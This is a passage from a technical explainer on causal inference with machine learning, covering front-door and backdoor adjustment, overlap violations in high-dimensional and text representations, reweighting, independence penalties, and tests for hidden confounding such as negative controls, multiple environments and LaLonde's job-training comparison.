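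For the mediator M, the method retrieves short facts such as "apple is red" from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. It then uses the geometric mean to move both averages in the front-door formula, over m and over x′, inside the softmax. The implementation replaces the weights P(x′) with P(x′|h), where h is the network's current state, which depends on the image and the words written so far. The network computes these weights by attention over a dictionary of image features.

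This replacement matters. In the smoking example, the front-door formula gives smokers and non-smokers equal weight because each make up half the population, and the cancer rate after setting everyone to smoke is 54.75%. Suppose the weights depend on the person instead, and give smokers a weight w when the person smokes:

w × 14.75% + (1 − w) × 94.75%

At w = 0.9 the result is 22.75%, and at w = 1 it is 14.75%, the rate from conditioning. The more the attention favours images similar to the current one, the closer the formula comes to P(y|x). If the weights are fixed and the network combines its inputs by adding them, the average over x′ is a constant again, and only ordinary attention to M remains.

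Wang and colleagues' navigation agent uses the same construction alongside its backdoor module. M consists of features that attention selects from the current input, x′ ranges over cluster centres from the training data, and both sets of weights depend on the input.

Yang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, apply the front-door formula when adapting a pre-trained image model to a new task. Their mediator is a slice of the image features, and the attention network that implements the formula replaces the weight p(x′) with p(x′|x). They say this approximation leaves the link from features to mediator partly intact, and they add a penalty on the mutual information between the features and the classifier's input. But the front-door formula needs that link, which carries the whole effect of X on Y. If the mutual information reached zero,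 the prediction would no longer depend on the image. A mild penalty may still reduce overfitting, and the method improves on earlier fine-tuning methods by up to 4.76%.

### Checking the front-door conditions

The front-door criterion requires that M intercept every directed path from X to Y, that no backdoor path from X to M be open, and that X block every backdoor path from M to Y.

Both networks violate the interception condition because X can influence the prediction without passing through M. The captioning network also feeds image features directly into the layer that chooses the next word, and the navigation agent has a gate that mixes the front-door features with the original ones.

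A less obvious problem concerns the recorded label. A person wrote the caption after looking at the photo, before the network existed. The facts that the network retrieves played no part in it, so the effect of the photo on the recorded caption bypasses M entirely. Suppose the network picks M at random with probabilities P(m|x). The recorded caption is then independent of M given the photo, so P(y|m,x′) = P(y|x′), and the front-door formula gives

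Σ_m P(m|x) Σ_x′ P(y|x′) P(x′) = P(y)

for every photo. Applied correctly to these data, the formula would produce the same distribution of captions whatever the photo showed. The layers avoid this only because they fit their output to the labels.

The two backdoor conditions hold almost automatically if the network computes M from X alone, because no common cause can then link M to X, and M doesn't vary within a single value of X. The captioning model doesn't quite meet this description. Yang, Zhang and Cai concede that they used words from the training captions to choose which facts to include, so the language data affect both M and Y. They also adjust for these words, again with weights that depend on the current state.

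But an M that doesn't vary given X violates positivity. *An expanded version of the front door criterion* (2024) lists P(x,m) > 0 alongside the three front-door conditions, and *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) requires every mediator value in the formula to occur under both treatments. If m = g(x), each x occurs with only one m, so P(y|m,x′) is undefined whenever g(x′) ≠ m. For example, if every smoker has tar in their lungs and no non-smoker does, models with very different effects of smoking fit the data equally well.

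If we keep only the x′ that do occur with m and rescale their weights to sum to 1, we get

Σ_x′ P(y|m,x′) P(x′|m) = P(y|m)

where x′ runs over the inputs with g(x′) = m. So the part of the formula that the data can support is ordinary conditioning on M. If M retains everything in X that is relevant to the label, this equals P(y|x).

A network can still output a number for a combination of m and x′ that never occurs. That number comes from how the network extrapolates, and more data of the same kind would not correct it.

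### What the front-door ablations measure

Yang, Zhang and Cai compared versions of their captioning model, adding one component at a time. CIDEr-D measures similarity to captions written by people, and the hallucination rate is the share of captions that mention an object missing from the image.

| Version | CIDEr-D | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 125.3 | 13.7% |
| With retrieved facts | 126.5 | 12.3% |
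| With retrieved facts and image dictionary | 127.6 | 10.5% |
| With retrieved facts, image dictionary and word dictionary | 128.2 | 10.2% |

According to the paper, the version with retrieved facts alone trains on P(y|x). It accounts for 1.2 of the 2.9 points gained, but it uses outside knowledge that could help any captioning model. The image dictionary is supposed to turn conditioning into intervention. It adds 1.1 points, lowers the hallucination rate, and improves accuracy on words for gender, colour and action. But its weights depend on the current image, so it works as a second attention layer that gives the network access to typical features from the training set. The experiments do not compare it with a dictionary with the fixed weights the formula requires, or with an extra attention layer of the same size.

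In the navigation agent, the front-door module alone raised the success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 75.27% to 76.50%, and adding the best backdoor module raised it to 77.82%. These buildings differ from those in training, so the comparison tests generalisation, unlike the tests on skin lesions. But the final gain is no larger than the drop caused by the backdoor module with fixed weights, and that module can't change what the agent can compute.

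## What changes when causal and confounding features are dependent?

Suppose that C and S are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that they agree in a share q of cases. They are independent at q = 0.5, agree nine times in ten at q = 0.9, and usually disagree at q = 0.1. The label depends on both:

P(Y=1|C,S) = 0.2 + 0.4C + 0.3S

Suppose also that C does not affect S, and that S blocks every backdoor path between C and Y. S then has the role that gender had in the drug example. Half of all cases have S = 1 whatever q is, so the backdoor formula gives

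P(Y=1|do(C=1)) = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75
P(Y=1|do(C=0)) = 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35

and the effect of setting C is 0.40 at every q. Conditioning instead uses the share of cases with S = 1 among those with the observed C, which is q when C = 1 and 1 − q when C = 0:

P(Y=1|C=1) = 0.6 + 0.3q
P(Y=1|C=0) = 0.2 + 0.3(1 − q)

The difference between these is 0.1 + 0.6q.

| q | Share with Y = 1 when C = 1 | Share with Y = 1 when C = 0 | Difference | Effect of setting C |
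|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

If the weight on S were k instead of 0.3, the error would be k(2q − 1). This is a product, like the covariance identity it follows from, so the error is small when the dependence and the influence of S are both weak. For example, the error is 0.02 when k = 0.1 and q = 0.6.

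If C affected S, S would be a mediator, and the total effect of C would be 0.1 + 0.6q, so it would change with q.

### When the two features always agree

At q = 1 two of the four combinations never occur. The data show that Y = 1 in 90% of cases with C = S = 1 and in 20% of cases with C = S = 0. Let a be the missing rate for C = 1 and S = 0, and b the missing rate for C = 0 and S = 1. The effect of setting C is

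(0.9 + a)/2 − (b + 0.2)/2 = 0.35 + (a − b)/2

Since a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1, the effect can be anything from −0.15 to 0.85, and more data of the same kind would not narrow this range. Assuming that the influences of C and S add up, as they do in this system, only narrows it to −0.10 to 0.80.

Knowing what causes the label narrows down the effect much more. If S had no influence on the label, a would be 0.9 and b would be 0.2, so the effect would be 0.70. If C had no influence, the effect would be 0.

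### Few records in the rare combinations

When q is close to 1, the effect is identified but hard to estimate. Each rare combination contains a fraction (1 − q)/2 of the records, and the backdoor formula gives the rates in these small groups as much weight as those in the large ones. The table shows what happens with 1,000 records and how many records it would take to match the precision at q = 0.5.

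| q | Records in each rare combination | Standard error of the adjusted effect | Records needed to match q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 0.027 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.051 | 3,500 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.157 | 33,000 |

At q = 0.99, the adjusted estimate could easily be 0.1 or 0.7. The conditional difference has a standard error of only 0.023, but it averages 0.69 instead of 0.40. At q = 0.999, each rare combination is missing from about 60% of samples of 1,000.

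A more sophisticated estimator would not help much, because the standard errors in the table already attain the standard lower limit on variance for estimators that assume nothing about the form of the outcome rates. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) give this limit, which has the propensity in a denominator, in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*.

A flexible model can fit well on average and still make large errors in the rare groups. If a network at q = 0.99 gets the rates in both rare combinations wrong by 0.3, its mean squared error rises by only 0.0009. Xu and Gretton (2022), in *A Neural Mean Embedding Approach for Back-door and Front-door Adjustment*, prove that their neural estimator converges to the causal effect, but the proof has to convert average error into worst-case error. For discrete variables, the conversion factor is one divided by the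 probability of the rarest combination, so it is 4 at q = 0.5 and 200 at q = 0.99.

### Training at one q and testing at another

A different problem arises for prediction if q changes after training. Suppose we fit four predictors on unlimited data with q = 0.9 and test them where q = 0.1. We score them by squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label.

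| Predictor | Accuracy at q = 0.9 | Accuracy at q = 0.1 | Squared error at q = 0.9 | Squared error at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses C and S | 82% | 58% | 0.137 | 0.233 |
| Uses C, by conditioning | 82% | 58% | 0.145 | 0.299 |
| Uses C, with the rates after setting C | 82% | 58% | 0.160 | 0.256 |
| Uses S only | 81% | 49% | 0.151 | 0.350 |

The predictor that uses S alone loses one point of accuracy in training and nine points at q = 0.1, where it does no better than guessing. A small validation set from the training source could easily miss the one-point gap.

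At q = 0.1, the predictor that conditions on C gives 0.87 and 0.23, but the correct probabilities are 0.63 and 0.47. It still picks the more likely label, but it is so overconfident that always predicting 0.55, the overall share with Y = 1, would have a lower squared error (0.248). The interventional rates, 0.75 and 0.35, are off by 0.12 at both values of q, so they avoid very large errors but are less accurate than conditioning on C where the training association still holds.

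If S is a cause of the label, the predictor that uses both C and S stays correct, and its accuracy falls only because cases in which C and S disagree are harder to classify. If S is only associated with the label, as the background of a photo is, P(y|c,s) can change between training and testing.

### Overlap in high dimensions

In the example, S has only two values. In practice, a network represents S as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, computed from the same photo or text as C. If the vector retains enough of the input to determine C, then P(c|s) is 0 or 1 for every s, as when q = 1, even if animals and backgrounds vary independently in the world.

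Researchers who work with many covariates usually call positivity "overlap". Strict overlap requires every propensity to lie between some η and 1 − η, and D'Amour and colleagues show how restrictive this is when S has many components. Under strict overlap, no classifier can predict C from S with an accuracy above 1 − η, so if η = 0.1, a classifier that reaches 95% proves that strict overlap fails.

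Strict overlap also limits how far the features can differ between cases with C = 1 and cases with C = 0. Suppose the two groups are equally large, η is 0.1, and the p features are independent of one another within each group, with variance 1. The average difference in feature means can then be at most 2.67/√p standard deviations, which is 0.27 for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this a strong requirement for observational studies. The condition is stricter still for normally distributed features, since any difference in means produces propensities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1.

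Many weak associations with C can together push propensities close to 0 or 1. Suppose each feature agrees with C in 55% of cases, independently of the others. With 11 such features, a case where all of them equal 1 has a propensity above 0.9. With 100 features, about half of all cases have a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9, and with 1,000 features 99.8% do.

A common response is trimming, or dropping the cases with extreme propensities. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of cases with a propensity between η and 1 − η is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. If a classifier predicts C from S with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of cases remain after trimming at 0.1. Trimming also estimates the effect only among the remaining cases, which can differ from the effect in the full population if the effect varies between cases.

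Adding features doesn't always make the propensities more extreme. If C depends on only a few of the features, or on one hidden factor that all of them reflect, the propensities get no more extreme than those few features or that factor would make them. For the remaining cases, D'Amour and colleagues suggest changing the covariates instead of the sample, to remove information that only predicts C while keeping whatever is needed to block the backdoor paths.

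### Errors in separating C from S

Suppose q = 0.9 and we record S incorrectly in 10% of cases. The adjusted effect becomes 0.546, so adjusting removes only about 40% of the error in the conditional difference, which is 0.64. At q = 0.5 the same recording mistakes would do no harm, because there would be no confounding to remove. Separating C from S accurately therefore matters more when they are dependent.

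The opposite mistake is to let part of C into S. Suppose we record S perfectly, but the representation also contains a copy of C that is right 99% of the time. The backdoor formula would still give exactly 0.40 with unlimited data, but with 1,000 records the rarest combinations would now average half a record each. If the copy were perfect, the formula would be undefined.

In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) describe both mistakes with one quantity, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting the treatment from the representation. They compare it with the same error rate for the true confounders. In the example, the error rate for predicting C is 10% from the true S, 18% from the noisy S, which suggests that the noisy S has lost some of the confounding, and 1% from the version with the leaked copy. The comparison is more a guide to thinking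 than a test, because nobody can compute the error rate for confounders they haven't measured.

The way we train a model of S can also undo the adjustment. Israel, Grover and Van den Broeck (2023), in *High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment*, consider treatments, outcomes and confounders that are all high-dimensional, such as X-ray images. Summing over every s is then impossible, so they fit one model of P(s) and another of P(y|c,s), and use a third network to propose values of s that matter for a given c and y. They prove that training all three together on a single objective can make the estimate converge to log P(y|c), the result of conditioning. The networks' values of s drift away from the recorded ones, and the model of P(y|c,s) stops depending on s. To prevent this, they fit the first two models to the recorded data, freeze them, and then train only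 the third.

### Texts as treatments: random assignment is not enough

Social scientists who study how a feature of a text, such as politeness or an attack on an opponent, affects readers have worked through these problems in the most detail. Here C is the feature of interest, S is everything else in the text that influences readers, and Y is their response. Changing C requires rewriting some of the text, which may also change S.

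Fong and Grimmer show in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* that randomly assigning texts to readers doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the readers comparable but not the texts. For the difference in average responses to equal the effect of C, they require either that C and S be independent across the texts or that S have no effect on the average response. These are the two conditions under which conditioning and adjustment agree, applied to text features.

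Their invented example concerns the effect of negative campaign advertisements (C) on turnout (Y), where some advertisements focus on policy (S). A negative tone lowers turnout by 5 percentage points when the advertisement is not about policy and by 11 points when it is. Half of the advertisements are about policy, so the average effect is −8 points. But only a quarter of the negative advertisements focus on policy, compared with two thirds of the other advertisements, and the raw difference in turnout is −10.7 points.

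Independence can't hold for every feature of a text. For example, if C labels an advertisement as negative, switching the label on 20% of the advertisements in each group produces another feature that is correlated with C. Fong and Grimmer therefore have to assume that some set of features, together with C, accounts for how readers respond on average. They also require that every value of S occur both with and without C.

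One review found 51 articles from 2015 to 2019 in two leading political science journals that used a text as a treatment. In about two thirds of the survey experiments, another feature of the text could have produced the effect. For example, one experiment compared a message that appealed to ethnic identity to encourage voting with a message that encouraged recycling, so the texts differed in many ways besides the ethnic appeal.

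Every possible confounding feature of a text is on the page, so a researcher who thinks of one can measure it and adjust for it. Fong and Grimmer also recommend writing many versions of each text instead of one. They warn against adjusting for consequences of C, such as the gloomy tone of a negative advertisement, because these are part of the treatment.

### Adjusting for the whole text

Adjusting for the whole text with a language model avoids having to think of each feature to measure. But Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, point out that the text determines C, so every propensity is then 0 or 1. They call this overlap violation apparent because it may come from a part of the text that reflects only C and does not need adjusting for.

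Gui and Veitch don't assume independence. They assume that C still varies after they discard that part of the text, that the text contains every common cause of C and Y, and that readers perceive the feature the writer intended. Because they don't know which part to discard, they train a language model to predict each text's outcome twice, with C and without C, and adjust only for these two predictions.

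In the worked example, the two predictions are 0.5 and 0.9 when S = 1, and 0.2 and 0.6 when S = 0. The pair determines S but gives no further information about C, so the propensities are q and 1 − q. At q = 1 the violation becomes real rather than apparent, because no record shows the outcome for C = 0 and S = 1. The prediction for that combination is therefore an extrapolation.

They tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products and simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true effect. The baseline simply averages the predicted outcomes. The new method had a lower average bias in seven of eight settings. Its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 57% to 87% of runs, compared with at most 2% for the baseline. That is a large improvement, but the intervals are still too narrow.

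### Separability in place of independence

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, have a language model write the texts or repeat existing ones word for word, then derive S from the model's internal representation of each text. Their key assumption is separability, which means that neither C nor the confounding features are a function of the other. It must be possible to write a biography with or without a military career while everything else that influences voters stays the same.

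Separability can hold even when C and S are strongly associated. In the worked example, it holds at every q between 0 and 1, provided that C does not affect S, and fails at q = 1. Imai and Nakamura prove that separability implies overlap. Separability doesn't make the rare combinations more common, so at q = 0.99 an analyst would still need far more data.

The order of estimation also matters. Imai and Nakamura's network first learns a summary of the representation that predicts the outcome, and then they estimate the propensity from that summary. Many earlier methods, including Gui and Veitch's, also train the representation to predict C. Imai and Nakamura object that the representation then retains everything the text reveals about C, which pushes the propensities to 0 and 1.

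Imai and Nakamura ran simulations with 4,000 generated biographies of politicians. C was whether a biography contained the word "military", "veteran" or "army", and S was its topic and sentiment. The new method had smaller errors than two methods based on the older language model BERT, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. Every method did badly when they defined C and S by two topics that shared most of their keywords, probably because separability failed.

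They then reanalysed an experiment in which voters rated real candidates' biographies from 0 to 100. Only 7% of the 5,291 ratings concerned a candidate with a military background.

| Method | Effect of military background | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura | +4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| BERT, predicted outcomes only | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| BERT, with propensities | +45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

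The true effect is unknown, but an effect of 46 points on a 100-point scale isn't credible. With the BERT representation, all 5,291 estimated propensities were below 0.01 or above 0.99.

C and S can remain dependent even when a language model writes the texts, because the model has learned which words go together. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) considers steering, which means pushing a language model towards a concept while it writes. According to the paper, steering probably shifts related features too, so comparing steered and unsteered texts wouldn't isolate the concept's effect. Adjusting for the full text doesn't solve this, because it again makes every propensity 0 or 1.

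*GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2026) applies separability to one segment of a text at a time and proves that, within each segment, every value of C can then occur with every value of the confounding features. Like Imai and Nakamura's result, this concerns which combinations are possible, not how often they occur.

### Removing the words that define the treatment

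Neubrander and colleagues consider treatments defined by particular words, such as positive or negative sentiment in a review, and remove those words before a model learns the representation. "I loved this book" and "I hated this film" then differ only in the product, which may be a real confounder.

Instead of independence, they assume that the remaining text contains no information about C beyond what the true confounders contain. Under this assumption, they prove that if the true confounders satisfy overlap, any representation of the remaining text does too, with the same bound on the propensities. The proof suits topic models, which ignore word order. For language models, they replace the words with a placeholder instead of deleting them. This keeps the sentence intact, but the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

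On Amazon reviews of health products with simulated yes-or-no outcomes, the raw difference between treated and untreated products was off by 0.15 under weak confounding and 0.23 under strong confounding. The masking method was off by 0.03 and 0.10, so it left a good part of the bias in place when confounding was strong. With masking, 87% to 98% of documents had propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 2% to 6% for Gui and Veitch's method.

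Researchers disagree about whether to train the representation to predict C. Neubrander and colleagues do so, using the masked text, because genuine confounders predict C. A method without this training did no better than the unadjusted difference in the two settings with yes-or-no outcomes, and removed only about 14% and 27% of the bias in the two with continuous outcomes. Imai and Nakamura leave it out and do well, but they start from a larger model's internal state. Neither paper tests the other's method, so it is unclear whether the results differ because of the training objective or because of what each method starts from.

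Text can also be the confounder rather than the treatment, as when a doctor's notes reflect what led to a prescription. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) assumes that a subset of the words contains all the confounding information and that positivity holds for that subset. Richer text makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing, but it also makes positivity less plausible.

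### Reweighting the data

An analyst who has recorded S can also give the records weights that remove an association. Two weightings are easy to confuse because they break different links:

- Weights of P(s)/P(s|c) make C and S independent. They are the inverse propensity weights up to a constant for each c, and they need both C and S.
- Weights of P(y)/P(y|s) make the label and S independent. They don't require anyone to know C, which is convenient if C is whatever a network should learn from a photo.

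Which one is right depends on the causal graph. The table compares the worked example at q = 0.9, where S affects the label, with the 1,000 records from the gene example, where the label affects S. Each entry is the difference in the probability of Y = 1 between C = 1 and C = 0.

| Method | S affects the label | The label affects S |
|---|---|---|
| Correct effect of setting C | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Conditioning on C | 0.64 | 0.60 |
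| Weights that make C and S independent | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Weights that make the label and S independent | 0.25 | 0.60 |

When S affects the label, part of the association between them is a real effect, and removing it by weighting also distorts the effect of C. When the label affects S and C has no other link with S, the second weighting leaves P(y|c) unchanged and removes the information that S adds. A network trained on both features would predict 0.80 for C = 1 whatever the value of S. Random pairing has the same ideal solution, but it requires a network that has already separated C from S.

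Weights can't create combinations that never occur, and they make estimates less precise when a combination is rare. If S matches the label in 90% of records, the weights are 0.56 for matching records and 5 for the others, and 1,000 weighted records are about as informative as 360 unweighted ones. If S matches the label in 99% of records, the weights are 0.51 and 50, and 1,000 weighted records are about as informative as 40 unweighted ones.

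### Penalising dependence between features

The alternative is to leave the records unchanged and penalise the network for any statistical dependence between its representations of C and S. If the real C and S are dependent, the penalty can make the network discard information about the label, and the worked example shows how much.

In the worked example C has two values, so every function of C is either constant or equivalent to C. At q = 0.9, only the constant functions are independent of S. A network that used only C and satisfied the penalty exactly would therefore predict 0.55 for every case, losing all the information C carries about the label. Its squared error would be 0.248, compared with 0.145 for conditioning on C.

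When C contains several features, the loss is partial. A sea turtle's flippers are correlated with water in the background because only animals that swim have them, while its shell pattern may be nearly independent of the background. A penalty would push the network to drop the flippers and keep the pattern, although both are good evidence of the species.

Satisfying the penalty doesn't prove that the network has found C, either. Let D be 1 when C and S agree and 0 when they don't. D is independent of S at every q, because C and S agree in a share q of cases whether S is 0 or 1. D and S together determine C, so a network could represent the input by D and S without losing information. D would then satisfy an independence penalty as the "causal" feature, even though D alone is useless for predicting the label, since Y = 1 in 55% of cases whether or not C and S agree.

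The penalty can also be applied to S instead of C, but then the adjustment has no effect. Adjusting for an S that contains no information about C gives the same answer as conditioning, which is 0.64 at q = 0.9.

Neubrander and colleagues show this in a topic-model simulation. They compared masking with LEACE, which erases every linear trace of a concept, here the treatment, from a representation. The true effect was 0.5, and the table gives the results of inverse propensity weighting over 1,000 runs.

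| Features used for adjustment | Bias | Propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | |
| All topics | 0.090 | 99.98% |
| All topics, after LEACE | 0.110 | about 0% |
| Topics learned from masked text | 0.009 | 1.7% |

LEACE restored overlap completely but returned the unadjusted estimate, with the same bias and variance. Judged on overlap alone, it would have looked like the best method. LEACE is a single projection, not a penalty applied during training. A mild penalty would do less damage, but the more completely either one restores overlap, the less adjustment remains.

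Weights and penalties can be combined. Once the weights have made the real C and S independent, the network can satisfy the penalty in the weighted data without losing any information about C. If the label affects both C and S and nothing else links them, a penalty within each label class is simpler. It leaves C intact because C and S are already independent among cases with the same label, as in the condition that Veitch and colleagues derive for such data. In the worked example, that penalty would also discard signal, because C and S remain dependent among cases with the same label.

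## How can one tell whether the required independence holds?

Suppose that half of 1,000 patients take a drug, and that 400 of the 500 takers recover, compared with 100 of the 500 others. Two causal models fit these counts exactly:

- The drug works. Nothing affects both who takes it and who recovers, and it raises the probability of recovery from 20% to 80%.
- The drug does nothing. Half of the patients have a mild form of the illness and always recover, and half have a severe form and never do. The drug is taken by 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones.

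If everybody took the drug, 80% would recover in the model where it works and 50% in the model where it does nothing. Both models give the same probability to every combination of X and Y, so more records can't help us choose between them.

For any joint distribution P(x,y), we can build an unconfounded model and a confounded model that both produce it. The unconfounded model draws x from P(x) and then y from P(y|x), so P(y|do(x)) = P(y|x). In the confounded model, a hidden variable U is a pair of values drawn from P(x,y). X copies the first value and Y copies the second, so X has no effect on Y and P(y|do(x)) = P(y). Recording covariates Z doesn't rule out confounding, because U could be a pair drawn from P(x,y|z).

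Any check therefore needs something besides records of X, Y and Z from one population. In *Detecting Unobserved Confounders*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026) propose a test that uses only such records. They regress Y on X and Z twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on records with large values of X and Z. They claim that with unlimited data the two regressions agree if and only if there is no hidden confounder. But if the regression is flexible enough, both versions return the average of Y for each combination of X and Z, whether or not there is a hidden confounder. In the drug data, the best predictions are 0.8 for takers and 0.2 for the others, however we weight the two groups. A disagreement means that the fitted functions are too simple to follow the averages. A hidden cause can make the averages too complex for those functions, but so can an ordinary curved relationship.

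### Two adjustment sets that should agree

Two valid adjustment sets, such as socioeconomic status and weight in the earlier drug example, must give the same P(y|do(x)), which *The Effects of Interventions* describes as a testable constraint on the data. We can test it by checking whether the two adjusted estimates differ by more than sampling error. If they do, at least one set is invalid or one of the regressions is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

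Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that the same example also has a hidden gene that affects both drug use and recovery:

- Status and the gene are independent fair coins, and weight (0 or 1) matches status 80% of the time.
- The probability of taking the drug is 0.1, plus 0.4 for high status and 0.4 for the gene.
- The probability of recovery is 0.2, plus 0.3 for high weight and 0.3 for the gene. The drug has no effect.

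Adjusting for status gives an effect of 0.143, and adjusting for weight gives 0.127. Both are badly wrong, but they differ by only 0.016, which sampling error would usually hide in a study of 1,000 people.

The check has no power if the adjustment sets differ only by variables unrelated to treatment, such as a patient's birthday. Getting a stable estimate after adding such variables one by one provides no evidence about confounding.

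### Negative controls

A negative control is either an outcome that we know X can't affect or an exposure that we know can't affect Y. For example, a flu vaccine can't prevent broken bones. If vaccinated people have fewer fractures than similar unvaccinated people, they were probably healthier to begin with, and this may also explain some of their lower rate of winter hospital admissions.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers list the hidden causes they are worried about, choose a control that shares them, and repeat the main analysis with the control in place of X or Y. Researchers should decide in advance what counts as a null result. The method assumes that the control shares its sources of bias with the variable it replaces, which no data can verify. In a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% explained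 why they made this assumption.

An association with the control indicates a problem, but not necessarily confounding. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, list measurement error, selection of records and missing data as other possible sources. They also warn that a control may be much less sensitive to the hidden cause than the outcome of interest is.

Suppose that 60% of vaccinated people and 40% of unvaccinated people are robust, and that the vaccine does nothing. Frailty raises the risk of a fracture from 10% to 12%, but raises the risk of a winter admission from 10% to 40%. The two groups then differ by 0.4 percentage points in fractures and by 6 points in winter admissions. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error for the difference in fractures is about 0.6 points, so a test comparing fractures would miss the difference about 90% of the time.

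Subtracting the control's association from the main result removes the bias only if the bias has the same size in both, which is unlikely if, say, the control is a yes-or-no variable and the outcome is a blood pressure reading. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen's method avoids this assumption. Suppose that X changes everyone's outcome by the same amount θ, and that Y₀, the outcome without treatment, captures everything that links the control W to X. Since Y₀ = Y − θX, W depends on X and Y only through Y − θX. If we regress W on X and Y, the coefficient on X is therefore −θ times the coefficient on Y, so θ is minus the ratio of the X coefficient to the Y coefficient. For example, coefficients of −1 on X and 0.5 on Y imply an effect of 2. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that the estimate is biased if the effect varies between people, if Y₀ captures only some of the hidden causes, or if Y contains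 measurement error.

Another approach uses dozens of negative controls to estimate how far a study's results typically stray from zero when there is no effect, and widens the confidence intervals to match. This works only if the controls, taken together, are subject to the same biases as the main comparison.

### Data from several environments

Differences between hospitals, schools or countries can reveal a hidden cause that data from one place can't. Suppose hospital s gives each patient a dose X, and the dose has no effect on the outcome Y:

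X = a_s + U + noise
Y = b_s + U

Here a_s is the hospital's usual dose, b_s is how well its patients do for other reasons, and U is a hidden feature of the patient. U and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. Half of any departure from the usual dose is due to U on average, so within hospital s

average of Y given X = b_s + (X − a_s)/2 = (b_s − a_s/2) + X/2

The intercept of this regression contains a_s, so hospitals with higher usual doses will have lower intercepts even if usual doses are unrelated to other influences on outcomes. If U did not affect Y, the intercept would be b_s and this pattern would not appear.

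Karlsson and Krijthe (2022) based a test on this idea in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, and it does not require linear models. They take two patients from each hospital and test whether one patient's treatment helps to predict the other's outcome, given the other's own treatment and the covariates of both. It shouldn't if there is no hidden confounder. If there is one, it can, because the first patient's dose indicates what is usual at that hospital, and so whether the second patient's dose was unusually high.

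The effective sample size of each such test is the number of hospitals, so the test is repeated with new pairs and the results are combined. A simpler test checks whether patients with the same treatment have different outcomes in different hospitals. In simulations without confounding, the simpler test's false alarm rate rose as outcomes varied more between hospitals for other reasons, while the new test's rate stayed at the intended 5%.

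A newer version of the test by Karlsson and Krijthe, in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025), follows the algebra above more directly. In each environment they regress X on Z, and Y on X and Z. They measure how strongly the two sets of coefficients vary together across environments, and compare this with the result after randomly shuffling one set between environments. They repeat the fitting on resampled data to account for estimation error in the coefficients. In simulations their test detected confounding more often than the 2022 test, and adding environments helped more than adding records to each one.

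Both tests assume that a_s and b_s vary independently. If better-funded hospitals use higher doses and also have better nursing, either test can reject even when there is no hidden confounder. A rejection therefore means that there is a hidden confounder, the mechanisms are not independent, or, for the 2025 test, the regressions have the wrong form. When Karlsson and Krijthe fitted straight lines to data from a quadratic model, the false-alarm rate rose above 5%.

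A non-rejection may mean that there are too few environments, or that hospitals differ in neither their treatment habits nor the distribution of U. The 2022 paper argues that dependent mechanisms can only produce false alarms, so a non-rejection can be taken as a sign of no hidden confounding. But that argument assumes that exact cancellation does not occur. In the example, if b_s rises by half a unit for every unit of a_s, the intercepts no longer vary with the usual dose, and the coefficient-based test misses the hidden cause.

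### Comparing observational data with a trial

Data from a randomised trial can be used to test the independence assumption, ignorability. Liu and Xie propose estimating the effect separately from trial data and observational records, using inverse propensity weights for the measured covariates in both. They then resample both datasets many times and reject ignorability if the 95% interval for the difference between the two estimates excludes zero.

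A rejection can come from a hidden confounder, from adjusting for a consequence of treatment, or from a real difference in the effect between the two populations. A non-rejection may only mean that the trial was small. The test compares averages, so it can't detect biases that cancel between groups.

Their example illustrates the risk. They used Tennessee's class-size experiment, which randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes, and sampled 200 pupils to serve as the trial. They built a confounded dataset from the rest, in which the type of school location was related to both class size and test scores. The trial gave an effect of about 25 points. Without adjusting for location, the observational estimate was 41.4 and the test rejected. With the adjustment, the estimate was 29.6 and the test did not reject.

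According to the paper, however, the researchers built the confounded data by selecting pupils based on their scores. In urban and suburban schools they dropped the lower-scoring half of the pupils in small classes, and elsewhere they dropped the higher-scoring half of the pupils in regular classes. This exaggerates the benefit of small classes within every type of location, so ignorability fails even after conditioning on location. The test did not reject in the case they present as unconfounded, so it missed this violation.

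### LaLonde's job-training data

The best-known comparison of this kind is a 1986 study by the economist Robert LaLonde. The National Supported Work programme gave up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, and assigned applicants to training or to a control group at random. LaLonde replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, and checked whether standard regressions could recover the experimental result. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe the male samples:

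| | Trainees | Randomised controls | Population survey | Income panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 297 | 425 | 15,922 | 2,490 |
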